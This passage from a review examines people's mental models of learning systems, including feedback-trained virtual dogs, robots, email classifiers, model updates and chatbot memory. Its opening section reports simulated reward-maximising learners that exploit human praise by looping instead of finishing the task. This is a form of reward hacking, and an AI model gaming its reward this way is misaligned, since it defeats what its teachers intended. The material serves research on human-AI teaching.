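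*V* = −0.5 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × *V*,

which gives *V* = 0.4/0.19, or about 2.11. A dog that maximises reward will never go in.

The owner could prevent this in several ways, and so could the designer:

| Rewards and discount | Back and forth forever | Going in |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 2.11 | 1 |
| Step back costs 1 instead of 0.5 | −0.53 | 1 |
| Reaching the house earns 3 instead of 1 | 2.11 | 3 |
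| Discount of 0.5 instead of 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

People can easily make any of these changes if they know that the dog adds up its rewards, but they have no reason to if they think of praise as a comment on the last step.

Ho and colleagues tested whether people would find this out themselves by teaching a learner that responded to their feedback. They ran three versions with 180 people each, two with dogs and one with a virtual child. Some learners maximised reward, while others treated each reward or punishment as evidence of what the teacher considered correct. People usually taught the whole task to the learners that interpreted their feedback. The reward-maximisers learned to stay on the path, but often kept moving along it to collect more praise and never reached the end.

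People praised the reward-maximisers no less for these intermediate steps, even after watching them exploit the praise. In one version, they gave slightly more praise to the learners that could plan ahead, which were best at exploiting it. Simulated teachers who gave a large reward only at the house, and punished entering the garden or going backwards, could teach every type of learner, so the difficulty came from people's teaching habits.

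This is some of the clearest evidence that misunderstanding a learner's update rule can ruin feedback. It is still indirect, because Ho and colleagues inferred people's beliefs from the rewards they gave. Ten short game days may also have been too few for people to notice the problem and try something else. In an earlier experiment, the dog improved on a fixed schedule regardless of feedback, and people gradually praised it less. After it had performed perfectly for seven days, the total reward for the six-step loop was no longer significantly above zero.

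Treating rewards and punishments as messages may work well between people. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people also interpret punishment as a message, and expect a harmless punishment that conveys the message to be as effective as a harmful one.

### Changing the learner to fit the teacher

If people keep giving feedback as a comment on behaviour, a designer can build a learner that interprets it that way. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) did this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, after finding that people's feedback depends on what the learner usually does.

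They asked people to train another virtual dog, which they described as already bad, alright or good at the task. The dog behaved as described in the first two rounds. In the third, every dog took the same "alright" route, which avoided the forbidden tiles but was longer than necessary. On a scale from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise), people gave the first step of this route an average of +9.8 if their dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good.

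MacGlashan and colleagues compare this feedback to the advantage function, a quantity from reinforcement learning:

advantage = value of the action − average value of what the agent does now.

Suppose a dog can take three routes, worth 0, 5 and 10. The middle route has an advantage of 5 and deserves praise if the dog nearly always takes the worst route, but it has an advantage of −5 if the dog nearly always takes the best one. As the dog switches from the worst route to the best, the best route's advantage falls from 10 to 0, much as people stop praising something a pupil has mastered.

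People's feedback doesn't match advantage perfectly. People punished a dog that had always taken the "alright" route when it took that route again, even though its advantage was zero because it was doing no better or worse than before. They may have been comparing its behaviour with what they wanted, or they may have lost patience.

Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses feedback to change the policy directly. Positive feedback makes the last action more likely in that situation, negative feedback makes it less likely, and larger numbers have a larger effect. In the example of the dog outside the house, +1 for a step forward makes stepping forward more likely, and −0.5 makes stepping back less likely. The algorithm doesn't add up the praise the dog could get by going back and forth, so it no longer favors the loop.

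People typically give feedback 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are judging, so COACH applies it to what the robot was doing slightly earlier. COACH also leaves the policy unchanged when it receives no feedback. With TAMER, an earlier method that assumes feedback does not depend on the learner's current behaviour, a robot can unlearn a behaviour once its trainer stops praising it.

MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to train five behaviours on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds. They trained it themselves, so the result shows that the method can work on a real robot but not how well a novice could train one. The proof that COACH converges assumes that the feedback has the right form. To give exactly the right feedback, a teacher would have to know the learner's policy, but in practice the teacher estimates it by watching what the robot does.

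So COACH still depends on the teacher having a mental model, but an easier one to acquire, because the teacher needs to know only how the robot behaves now and not how it learns. People seem to be good at judging current behavior. In one experiment by Ho and colleagues, participants' ratings of the dog's ability closely followed its actual ability from day to day (average correlation of 0.95).

But people will not always give feedback in the form an algorithm expects. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) examined three forms that trainers are likely to use: comments on whether an action is correct, ordinary rewards, and advantages. They found that COACH can learn inferior behaviour under all three, and proved that a modified version, E-COACH, converges under each.

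### Comparing what people meant with what the robot learned

Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, tried to correct the teacher's mental model rather than change the learner. A mental model mismatch is a gap between what a teacher thinks a learner is learning and what the learner actually learns. They devised a score for this mismatch and used it as feedback during teaching.

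In one study, 150 people recruited online taught a virtual robot a puzzle called Superdoku. It resembles sudoku but uses 27 tokens of different shapes, colours and sizes on a three-by-three grid. No shape, colour or size may appear twice in any row or column. The robot could solve the puzzle once it had the necessary concepts, such as "blue" or "all the shapes must be different".

In each of up to 25 rounds, the participant showed the robot three tokens. Three blue tokens taught it "blue", and three different shapes taught it "unique shapes". Participants had to work out that the robot learned in this way. They also wrote down, in at most ten words, what they were trying to teach. The robot did not use this text. A separate "supervisor" program passed it to a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, which matched it against a list of concepts the robot could learn.

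Richter and colleagues define the mismatch score for a round as

1 − (number of learned concepts that the teacher intended / number of concepts learned),

and set it to 1 if the robot learned nothing. A score of 0 means that everything the robot learned was intended. They give three examples:

| What the teacher wanted to teach | Tokens shown | What the robot learned | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique colours | Blue, red and yellow | Unique colours | 0 |
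| Different shapes and colours | Blue circle, red circle, yellow square | Unique colours | 0.5 |
| Large tokens | Three small ones | "Small" | 1 |

The middle example doesn't fit the formula. The robot learned one concept, and the teacher had intended it, so the score should be 1 − 1/1 = 0. The score is 0.5 only if you divide by the two concepts the teacher intended, not the one the robot learned. As written, the formula doesn't penalise a teacher for failing to convey part of a lesson, as long as the robot learns at least one intended concept.

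The last example is also odd. Its three small tokens had different shapes and colours, so by the rules of the game they should also have taught the robot "unique shapes" and "unique colours". The round would then have taught the robot several concepts but received the worst possible score.

There were three groups of 50 participants. In one, the supervisor gave feedback based on the average mismatch score so far. In another, it indicated only whether the robot had learned anything in the last round. The third group got no feedback from the supervisor. All participants wrote down their intentions and, every five rounds, saw the robot fill in the grid using what it had learned.

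| Feedback | Average score, out of 13 | Standard deviation | "I have a correct mental model" (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch score | 10.52 | 2.37 | 2.06 |
| Whether the robot learned | 9.54 | 3.42 | 2.24 |
| None | 8.88 | 3.43 | 2.28 |

The people who received the mismatch score taught the robot significantly more than those who received no feedback (p = 0.0032). Their advantage over the people who heard only whether the robot had learned anything is less certain. Richter and colleagues report p < 0.05, but they used a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit from the mismatch score. A two-sided test of the same figures gives a p-value of about 0.10. The other two groups did not differ significantly from each other.

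There is less evidence that anyone understood the robot better. Richter and colleagues conclude that the mismatch score improved understanding, mainly because participants who received it taught more concepts as the session went on. But they may have taught more for other reasons. Participants' own ratings don't support the conclusion either, since the mismatch group rated their mental models no higher than the others did, and all three groups were very frustrated (4.3 to 4.6 out of 5). People can misjudge their own understanding, as AuPair's users did, so low ratings don't prove that they learned nothing. It would have been more informative to show participants three new tokens and ask what the robot would learn.

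The score captures only a small part of a mental model. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that an intention differs from a mental model and that they have simplified the mental model to a "basic layer". Someone who believes the robot reads the text box could write "unique colours", show three different colours and score 0, while someone who understands the robot perfectly could pick up the wrong token and score 1. Someone who writes "let's see what this does" to test a theory gets a bad score for a sensible experiment.

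The feedback may have worked for the simpler reason that a bad mismatch score showed people their lesson had gone wrong. Someone who meant to teach shapes but accidentally taught colours would be wrongly encouraged by hearing that the robot had learned something. But the score didn't show what the robot had learned instead. The supervisor had this information and could have given it to people directly. That might have helped more than any score, but the experiment didn't include a group that received it.

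### Robots that demonstrate what they have learned

A robot can also show people what it has learned by acting it out. Gu, Croft and Kulić (2024), in *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods*, tried this with 26 university staff and students, who taught a simulated robot to find its way across a grid to one of two goals. They steered the robot along routes of their choice. The program then used inverse reinforcement learning to work out rewards that would explain those routes, and planned its own routes from every position on the grid.

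After every five routes, half the participants watched five of the robot's own attempts, chosen to reflect how often it succeeded. The others saw these only at the end. Everyone saw the percentage of starting positions from which the robot reached a goal.

Everyone who watched the robot's attempts trained it to succeed from every position. In the other group, six people used up their ten sets of routes, and four of them never reached 100%. One person in this group said they "saw no change" in the performance figure and gave up. Seeing the robot get stuck in one corner could have shown them where to start the next demonstration.

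Participants also predicted what the robot would do from five random positions, both its next move and which goal, if any, it would reach:

| Correct predictions, out of 5 | Watched attempts | Did not watch |
|---|---|---|
| Next move, early | 2.31 | 1.54 |
| Next move, at the end | 4.00 | 3.31 |
| Goal reached, early | 3.30 | 1.90 |
| Goal reached, at the end | 4.80 | 3.90 |

People who had watched the attempts predicted significantly better on every measure, but they did not feel that they understood the robot better or rate their teaching more highly, and they were generally no more certain of their predictions. AuPair's untaught users, by contrast, had gained confidence but not understanding. Gu and colleagues suggest that people found it hard to judge the benefit because nobody tried both versions.

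This study gives better evidence than the mismatch study for the value of a mental model, because it measured understanding and teaching separately and both improved. It doesn't show that one caused the other. People who watch the robot fail can see where to teach next, even if they can't predict its behaviour elsewhere. The final predictions may also have been easier for people whose robots always reached a goal, since they could rule out failure. The groups were small, and a data error removed six people from the results on goals.

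Which of the robot's attempts people see also matters. Gu and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Sena and Howard in which teaching improved when the robot showed how well it could generalise to new positions. Seeing it start from positions people had already taught, or had chosen themselves, did not significantly help. When people choose the positions, they may check ones where they already expect to know the result.

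### When people step in, and when they don't

Once a robot is at work, people are more likely to supervise it than to teach it, and they step in when it is about to make a mistake. Designers of robots that learn from such corrections often treat the absence of a correction as approval. But Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, found that whether people correct a robot depends partly on what they expect of it.

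Sixty people each watched a robot arm move 64 coloured shapes to matching holes, and could push the arm to correct it. They thought the arm was learning from them, but it was following a script. For half of them, the arm headed for the right hole 75% of the time, and for the other half, 25%.

People failed to correct 2.8% of the competent robot's mistakes and 11.3% of the incompetent one's, although Wang and colleagues had expected them to trust the competent robot and so overlook more of its mistakes. They also made unnecessary corrections to 9.8% of the competent robot's good moves, compared with 2.0% of the incompetent one's. Wang and colleagues suggest that people had high expectations of the good robot and intervened as soon as it seemed to go wrong, but gave the bad one the benefit of the doubt. People who praised a formerly bad dog for an "alright" route were also judging it against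 its past performance.

They advise designers to be more cautious about treating silence as approval when the robot is competent. They base this on the share of uncorrected moves that were mistakes, which they give as 7.1% for the competent robot and 4.1% for the incompetent one. But these figures don't agree with the others. The incompetent robot was heading for the wrong place in 48 of its 64 moves. If people missed 11.3% of these, about five of the roughly 21 moves they left uncorrected were mistakes. For the competent robot, the same calculation gives about one mistake in every 100 uncorrected moves. Silence was therefore probably a much less reliable sign of approval when the robot was incompetent, because it made so many more mistakes.

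The experiment also varied how the arm moved. Robots normally take a short, efficient route, which looks natural to someone who already knows where the robot is going. A legible motion exaggerates its direction early on so that an onlooker can guess the target sooner. Wang and colleagues expected this to help people predict whether the robot would succeed, but found no significant effect on how accurately people corrected it. Each combination of competence and motion had only ten participants, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Even people who know where the arm is heading also still have to decide whether to intervene at once or wait.

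### How people would teach if they could choose

In all these experiments, the researchers decided what kind of feedback people could give. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) argue in *Teaching is a Process* that such restrictions hide how people would prefer to teach, because people have to keep adjusting to the learner's faults. To avoid this, they showed 34 people videos of one robot learning to clean a room and another learning to push a box of medication across a table. Each person described how they would help each robot at the early, middle and late stages of learning, for a total of 204 answers.

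From these answers, Hilpert and colleagues developed the TOSS framework, which divides a teaching decision into triggers, objectives, signals and strategies. For example, a teacher might notice that the robot keeps overshooting (the trigger), want it to be more precise (the objective), and tell it to slow down (the signal), as part of a plan to coach it step by step (the strategy).

People wanted to give the robot five kinds of signal: reward or punishment, suggested adjustments, demonstrations of the task, information such as a map of the room, and deliberate inaction. For example, one person would have avoided moving anything once the robot had begun to learn the best path. A teacher who deliberately does nothing may mean "carry on" or "let's see whether you can do it alone", and an algorithm that receives only rewards cannot distinguish between the two.

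This fits an earlier experiment that Amershi and colleagues describe, in which people could choose how to teach a simulated drone. The participants never relied on feedback alone, and generally used it only after teaching in some other way. The players who rewarded the empty bowl in Sophie's Kitchen may likewise have been trying to give an instruction with the only control they had.

The TOSS study can't show which of these methods would work, since nobody in it taught anything. It also leaves out much of what makes interactive teaching useful. Hilpert and colleagues think people's adjustments to a live learner hide their natural way of teaching, but those adjustments can also show that people are figuring out how the learner works, as they did for the cellist who trained a model of her bow strokes.

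## Mistaken beliefs about when a model is learning

The people who corrected Wang and colleagues' robot arm thought it was learning from their corrections, but it was following a script. They were wrong about whether the arm used their feedback at all, which is a more basic mistake than misunderstanding how a learner uses it. People can also make the opposite mistake of missing an update, such as a developer's release of a new version, and keep relying on what they knew about the old one.

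### An email classifier that never used its feedback

Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues ran two experiments for *No Explainability without Accountability*, each with 180 online workers. Participants imagined they had to sort their boss's email and were trying out a program that might help. The program used naive Bayes, as EluciDebug does, to sort 20 messages into hockey and baseball. For the first experiment, the researchers trained it on 16 messages. It was 76.5% accurate on test messages and got five of the 20 wrong. For the second, they trained it on 200 messages, and it was 94.4% accurate on test messages and got two of the 20 wrong.

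Half the participants saw explanations highlighting the three words that most influenced each prediction. A third of them gave the classifier no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected its labels, and a third chose three words that should decide each case. The researchers told those who gave feedback that the classifier would learn from it after the last message, but it never did. Any effect on people's opinions therefore came from giving feedback, not from seeing the model improve.

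With the weaker classifier, explanations made people more frustrated and feedback made them less so. The table shows how many agreed that they would feel frustrated if they used it for their boss's email:

| | No feedback | Feedback on labels | Feedback on words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 27% | 23% |
| Explanation | 73% | 62% | 48% |

Trust showed the opposite pattern: it was lower with explanations, and higher with either kind of feedback than with none. The explanations seem to have drawn attention to how poor the classifier was, and one participant complained that it often hadn't highlighted the best words. With the better classifier, average frustration was 2.6 out of 7 instead of 3.9, and average trust was 5.1 instead of 4.1. Neither explanations nor feedback significantly changed frustration with this classifier, but people who had to choose words without seeing an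 explanation trusted it less than people who had neither feedback nor explanations.

In the first experiment, 76% of participants who had chosen words expected the classifier to do better on the next set of messages, as did 59% of those who had given labels and 47% of those who had given no feedback.

The people who gave feedback had good reason to expect this, since the researchers had told them so. They would also have been right, because when Smith-Renner and colleagues added the feedback afterwards, the labels raised the weaker classifier's average accuracy to 83.6% and the words raised it to 86.2%. The better classifier had little room to improve and reached only 95.1% and 95.8%, yet people expected nearly as much improvement from it (an average rating of 5.0 out of 7, against 5.2 for the weaker one). Feedback from people who had seen explanations was no more useful, with a difference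 of less than 0.2 percentage points. This counts against the idea that explanations improve feedback, at least on a task where most people already know the answers.

The 47% are harder to explain. Of the 60 people who had given no feedback, 17 wrote that the classifier would learn from its own mistakes, and only 13% correctly said that it had nothing to learn from. One thought that "these programs get better as they function and learn algorithms". In the second experiment, one person wrote that such things "just get better at what they do the more they do them", and another that the machine "gains consciousness". The researchers had predicted that explanations would encourage such beliefs, because a person who can explain a mistake can usually learn from it, but they found no significant effect in either experiment.

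Participants also saw a message that the classifier had got wrong earlier and were asked how it would label the message now. In the first experiment, 82% of the people who had given feedback predicted that the classifier would label it correctly, compared with 53% of those who hadn't. This difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because the screen did not show the classifier's earlier answer, and someone who had forgotten that this was one of its five mistakes would naturally expect a correct label.

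The people who gave no feedback may also have been less confused than they seem. Every participant told the researchers the correct label for each message, to show that they knew it. The instructions said that these answers were not for the classifier, but someone who has just entered 20 correct answers could reasonably suppose that somebody will use them to improve it. Many commercial products improve this way, although this classifier did not.

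The experiments don't show whether the belief leads to worse feedback. Participants in the feedback groups had to respond to every message, so nobody could skip giving feedback on the assumption that the classifier would improve by itself. In both experiments, participants in all groups said it was important to be able to give feedback (6.4 and 6.3 out of 7).

### How correcting a model affects people's opinion of it

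People who chose words for the weaker classifier trusted it more than people who gave no feedback, but thought it was less accurate. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) found that feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy.

In their experiment, 153 people reviewed 90 images in three rounds. Boxes marked the faces that an AI system had supposedly found, though the researchers had drawn the boxes themselves and put mistakes in 18 of the images. Some participants only said whether each image was right or wrong. Others also deleted and drew boxes to correct the mistakes, and the researchers told them that the system would learn from this during a 45-second pause between rounds. But the researchers had fixed the system's accuracy in advance. For some people it rose from 70% to 90%, for others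 it fell from 90% to 70%, and for the rest it stayed at 80%.

People who corrected the boxes thought the system was less accurate and trusted it less than the others did (p < 0.01 for both), whether its accuracy was rising or falling. Honeycutt and colleagues had expected people to trust a system more if it improved after their feedback. They suggest that mistakes became more memorable because people spent longer fixing them than approving correct answers.

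They also asked the people who had made corrections whether the system used this information correctly. Those who saw its accuracy rise agreed more than those who saw it stay the same, although the system had used no corrections in either case. Those who saw it fall did not differ significantly from either group. So changes in accuracy did not reliably show people whether the system was learning from their corrections.

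The people who made corrections had more work to do than the others and also believed that the system was learning. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, separated these two factors with 107 people, some of them from the original experiment. Telling people that the system was learning had no significant effect. People who corrected boxes were more likely to think the system had got worse, but the difference in their accuracy estimates was borderline (p = 0.050) and the difference in trust was not significant. The abstract's claim that feedback lowered both is stronger than these results support. The study was also a weak test of the belief's effect, because people who were told that the system was updating agreed only mildly that it used their feedback correctly (4.71 out of 7).

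The follow-up's other two experiments used text. In one, 144 online workers checked whether a classifier had correctly sorted passages from history and computer science textbooks. In the other, 94 students did the same, but the order of the rounds varied so that easier passages at the end could not explain the results. The classifier was right 80% of the time in every round, but people in both experiments thought it was improving. This included people who could not correct it and had heard only that their answers would go to the researchers for quality control.

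In the follow-up, the face detector's accuracy also stayed constant, but people thought it was getting worse. So people can see a trend in a system that isn't changing, and the direction they see may depend on the task. The researchers suggest that a misplaced box is obviously a mistake, whereas the text classifier listed the words behind each decision, so people may gradually have come to accept its reasoning. They acknowledge that they did not test this explanation directly.

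In *Human Expectations and Perceptions of Learning in Machine Teaching*, Mishra and Rzeszotarski (2023) had people without machine learning expertise teach a classifier. They studied how participants' expectations, engagement and perceptions of the classifier's learning affected the teaching process and its outcome. They argue that designers need to allow for these factors if teaching tools are to work for a broad range of people.

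### Robots that only seem to learn

Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, propose a scale for how closely teaching and learning are linked in time. They devised it for robots, but it also fits a junk filter:

| Coupling | When the learner updates | A junk filter of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | Ignores every correction |
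| Singular | Once, after the teaching is over | Trains once on a folder of examples |
| Iterative | At intervals during the teaching | Retrains every night |
| Step | Continuously | Retrains after every click |

A learner can also combine several of these. For instance, a filter might block a sender at once but relearn which words matter only at night. Someone who sees the first change may assume that the second has happened too.

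Dallas and colleagues place each system on the scale twice, once by what the learner does and once by what the teacher can see. The difference shows how the teacher may be wrong about when the system is learning. The face detector, for example, had no coupling, but anyone who believed the explanation for the 45-second pauses would have thought its coupling was iterative.

Dallas and colleagues applied the scale to 20 papers on teaching robots. They found that people adapt even to robots that are not learning. Teachers exaggerated their movements, changed their timing and altered their demonstrations in response to a robot's gaze and other scripted behaviour. They call this an "illusion of perceived learning", and point out that the teachers' effort has no effect on what the robot does later.

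In *Robots Show Us How to Teach Them*, Vollmer, Mühlig and colleagues (2014) asked 59 adults to teach a humanoid robot eight everyday actions, such as cleaning a window with a sponge and hanging up a phone. The movement matters when cleaning a window, whereas hanging up a phone only requires the handset to end up on the hook. The robot copied the exact path for four of the actions and moved straight to the end position for the other four. By the researchers' definition, it made the wrong choice half the time. If it moved the sponge in a straight line, it would keep doing so however many times the participant chose to repeat the wiping demonstration.

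The robot's gaze also varied. For some participants it followed the object or moved ahead to where the object should go, while for others it moved at random or stayed fixed. Vollmer and colleagues conclude that the robot's reactions strongly shaped how people demonstrated the actions. Dallas and colleagues found that some robots in the 20 papers learned continuously, but none relied on continuous learning alone. They say the robot in Vollmer and colleagues' study came closest to appearing to learn this way, although it never updated its model.

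However, Vollmer and colleagues had told participants that the robot would try to replicate their movements, and it makes sense to demonstrate more clearly when a pupil seems not to understand. The study therefore shows that people may not notice when a robot isn't learning, but not that they would have assumed it was learning if nobody had suggested it. The same is true of the people who corrected the face detector. Better evidence of the beliefs people form on their own comes from those who gave the email and textbook classifiers no feedback and still expected or saw improvement.

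The review is preliminary, as Dallas and colleagues say. They selected the 20 papers from the 195 references of one earlier article and did not search systematically. Their finding about robots that don't learn rests mainly on three of the 20. This evidence is enough to show that people can adapt to such robots, but not how common this is or how much effort it wastes.

A false impression of learning may improve teaching. In another study they review, a robot changed position between demonstrations, which made it seem to learn from each one, although its model would be trained only once, at the end. Participants who taught this robot considered varied examples more important than participants who taught a stationary one, and their demonstrations produced better results. But the false impression may not explain those results, because a robot that starts from different places will get more varied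 demonstrations whatever its teacher believes.

### More accurate updates that make a team worse

People can also fail to notice a real update. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) examines how this affects people who rely on an AI system's advice. In its example, a doctor uses a system that predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will soon be back in hospital. After a year, the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and keeps trusting the system on those patients.

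Bansal and colleagues measure how far an update preserves what users have learned:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right.

A score of 1 means the new version makes no new mistakes, so someone who trusted the old version only where it was right can safely trust the new one in the same cases.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* describes an online game that tested the effect of AI updates. Players decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. They couldn't learn to judge the objects themselves, because the right answers were random, but they could learn where Marvin went wrong, for instance on blue squares. Accepting Marvin's advice earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Players could instead have the correct answer worked out for them, but this earned nothing.

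Marvin was right 80% of the time at first. Halfway through the 150 objects, an update raised its accuracy to 85% for some players. These players did better than players whose Marvin stayed at 80% if the update only removed mistakes. They did worse if it also introduced new mistakes, because they had to learn again when to trust Marvin.

The game's payments show how this can happen. Suppose there are 100 objects, including 20 blue squares, and Marvin is wrong about exactly those 20. A player who knows this accepts the advice on the other 80 and earns $3.20. Two different updates could each raise Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. A compatible update might leave it wrong only about the 15 small blue squares, while an incompatible one might make it right about every blue square but wrong about 15 red circles.

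| | Old version | Compatible update | Incompatible update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 85% | 85% |
| Compatibility with the old version | | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Player who goes by the old mistakes | $3.20 | $3.20 | $0.20 |
| Player who accepts everything | $0.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Player who knows the current mistakes | $3.20 | $3.40 | $3.40 |

After the incompatible update, the player who had learned its mistakes gets 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones from Marvin, and so earns only 20 cents. Someone who never learned anything about Marvin and accepts all its advice earns more. The loss lasts until the player notices and learns the new pattern.

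To test whether ordinary retraining causes this problem, Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger set always improved performance, but the compatibility scores for one common type of classifier were only 0.72 for predicting repeat offending, 0.66 for loan defaults and 0.40 for deaths in hospital.

The last figure means that the new version was wrong about 60% of the patients the old one had been right about. The new version could still be more accurate overall only if the old one was right about at most 62.5% of patients. Bansal and colleagues measured performance by how well the classifiers ranked patients by risk, so the new version may have ranked them better without making more correct predictions.

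They propose retraining with an extra penalty for new mistakes:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on the examples that the old version got right.

If λ is 1, a new mistake counts twice as much as a repeated one. In their tests, this penalty made updates somewhat more compatible with little loss in performance, though making them highly compatible reduced performance more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the method to individual users. The benefit varied widely among users, and some versions of the method did worse on average.

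### How a user's own corrections make a mental model out of date

Players in Bansal and colleagues' game had no part in updating the model. People who train a model interactively cause its updates themselves, but a single correct label can invalidate what they know about the model just as badly. For example, the midpoint learner puts its boundary halfway between the nearest negative and positive labels. Once the teacher has labelled items 0 and 1023, the learner gets items 300 to 511 wrong and everything else right. Suppose the teacher has checked this and therefore has a fully accurate mental model of the learner's mistakes.

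The teacher now labels item 300 as positive, and the boundary moves from 511.5 to 150. The learner's accuracy rises from 79% to 85%, much as Marvin's did. All 212 of the old mistakes disappear, but items 150 to 299, which the learner used to get right, are now wrong. The compatibility score is 662/812, or about 0.82. The teacher's earlier knowledge of which items the learner gets wrong is now wrong for 362 of the 1,024 items. Similarly, Alice's correction sent Bob's hockey messages to the right folder but his other messages to the wrong one.

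A correct mental model of a learner therefore goes out of date as the learner learns, but some parts of it last longer than others. Knowing which items the learner gets wrong is useful only until the next update, whereas a teacher who knows that the learner uses the midpoint can work out the new mistakes without testing anything. A teacher who doesn't know the rule has to keep checking, as the cellist did by playing each new version of her model. A study of a fixed system, such as the office door displays, cannot show this advantage of a structural mental model.

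Even a teacher who knows the rule needs to know that the model has updated. Microsoft's *HAI Guidelines AAAI Tutorial 2020 distribution* (2020) advises designers to update cautiously, notify users about changes and convey the consequences of users' actions. EluciDebug did some of this by marking the messages whose predicted folder had just changed. But a program can't mark which of its changed predictions are wrong unless it has the correct labels. Bansal and colleagues add that frequent updates leave people little time to relearn a system, and that the changes often can't be summarised in a form people can understand.

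Penalising new mistakes wouldn't have helped the midpoint learner's teacher either, because the penalty applies only to labelled examples that the old version got right, and the teacher had labelled nothing between 150 and 299. The penalty can protect much of what users have learned when a developer has 5,000 labelled examples, but usually not when a person has given only a few corrections.

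## Chatbots that remember, and models trained on users' reactions

Suppose Alice now lets a chatbot sort her email. It files a note about the project's budget under sports because the note mentions last night's hockey game. Alice tells it that budget notes always belong with the project, and the chatbot agrees and moves the note. Whether it will file a similar note correctly next week depends on the product, her settings and the kind of chat she opened.

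### Where a correction can go

Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes three kinds of memory in chatbot products. Parametric memory is what training has stored in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Contextual memory is the text the model works from when it writes a reply, including the conversation so far. External memory is anything the product stores outside the model, such as notes about the user, and can later add to contextual memory.

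Alice's correction enters contextual memory immediately. The model's weights don't change, but her correction is part of the text it uses to generate later replies in that chat. The effect ends when she opens a new chat, or when the old one grows too long for the model to process in full.

If the product also saves the correction in external memory, the correction can affect Alice's later chats, but nobody else's. If the company trains on the chat, the correction can change the weights of a later model and affect everyone who uses that model. That takes much longer, and one correction is a tiny part of the training data. If neither happens, the correction has no effect outside the chat.

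The table shows the rules for personal accounts as of late 2026. They come from OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* and *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* and *Is my data used for model training?*, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can later chats use a correction? | If memory is on | If memory is on | If memory is on |
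| Can the company train on an ordinary chat? | Yes, unless the user opts out | If the user allows it, or for safety purposes if the chat is flagged | If "Keep activity" is on |
| What can it train on if the user sends feedback? | The whole chat, even if the user has opted out | The whole chat | The feedback and the last 24 hours of chats, even if "Keep activity" is off |
| What does a temporary or "incognito" chat add? | No memories or training data | No memories or training data | No memories or training data |

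A thumbs-down is therefore a poor way for Alice to correct the chatbot. It can make the whole conversation available for training, but it may not affect her own later chats. Anthropic separates ratings from the user's identity and doesn't combine them with the user's other conversations, so a thumbs-down won't help Claude learn how Alice sorts her mail, though telling Claude in words might.

Whether OpenAI trains on a chat also depends on the type of account. By default, it does not train on chats from business accounts. If Alice makes the same correction in a personal account at home and a business account at work, only the one she makes at home may reach a later model, even though the program looks the same in both places.

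### What people think a chatbot remembers

For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 Chinese users in their late teens or twenties, mainly about ChatGPT's memory, and found four kinds of mental model.

Some people thought the chatbot's memory lasted for only one conversation. When it got stuck on a flawed instruction, they would open a new chat to "reset" it. This works if the instruction exists only in the old chat, but not if the product has saved it. Even a temporary chat may not help, because ChatGPT's temporary chats can use existing memories unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before starting.

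Others thought that the chatbot remembers by adding their conversations to its training data, and one of them worried that the company was using the data for training "from the very beginning". They were wrong about how memory works, since saving a memory doesn't change the model's weights, but the worry is reasonable because companies train on some chats. Participants also described leaving out or disguising personal details, and some avoided the memory feature altogether. Zhang and colleagues don't link these habits to one particular belief.

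A more technical group imagined the chatbot actively processing what they wrote. One person thought it adds each message to the text of the earlier ones, which is a fair description of contextual memory. Another thought it picks out important points and stores them separately, and that users can ask it to remember something. ChatGPT's saved memories work much like this, so this person would probably know how to make a correction last.

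The remaining mental model was not knowing how memory worked, which many participants reported, including an AI researcher who had never used it.

The study had 18 participants, too few to show how common each belief is. Zhang and colleagues also didn't test whether people with more accurate beliefs gave better corrections. The belief that a chatbot forgets everything between chats was once correct for many products, so some participants' knowledge may have been out of date.

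Lin describes as mistaken both the belief that language models learn from every chat and remember the user and the opposite belief that they remember nothing. Each is partly true, so Lin suggests asking where a particular product stores information and how it reuses it. The paper is a conceptual analysis and doesn't measure how many users hold these beliefs or how the mistakes harm them.

### Mistakes that a chatbot doesn't correct

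In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) looked for mistaken beliefs in what people had typed to a chatbot on a free website, where anyone could use OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. The chatbot could not browse the web, run programs, produce images or remember earlier conversations. The researchers used language models to screen 11,429 conversations about Python programming, then checked the likely cases by hand. They found 450 conversations in which someone seemed to expect an ability the chatbot didn't have.

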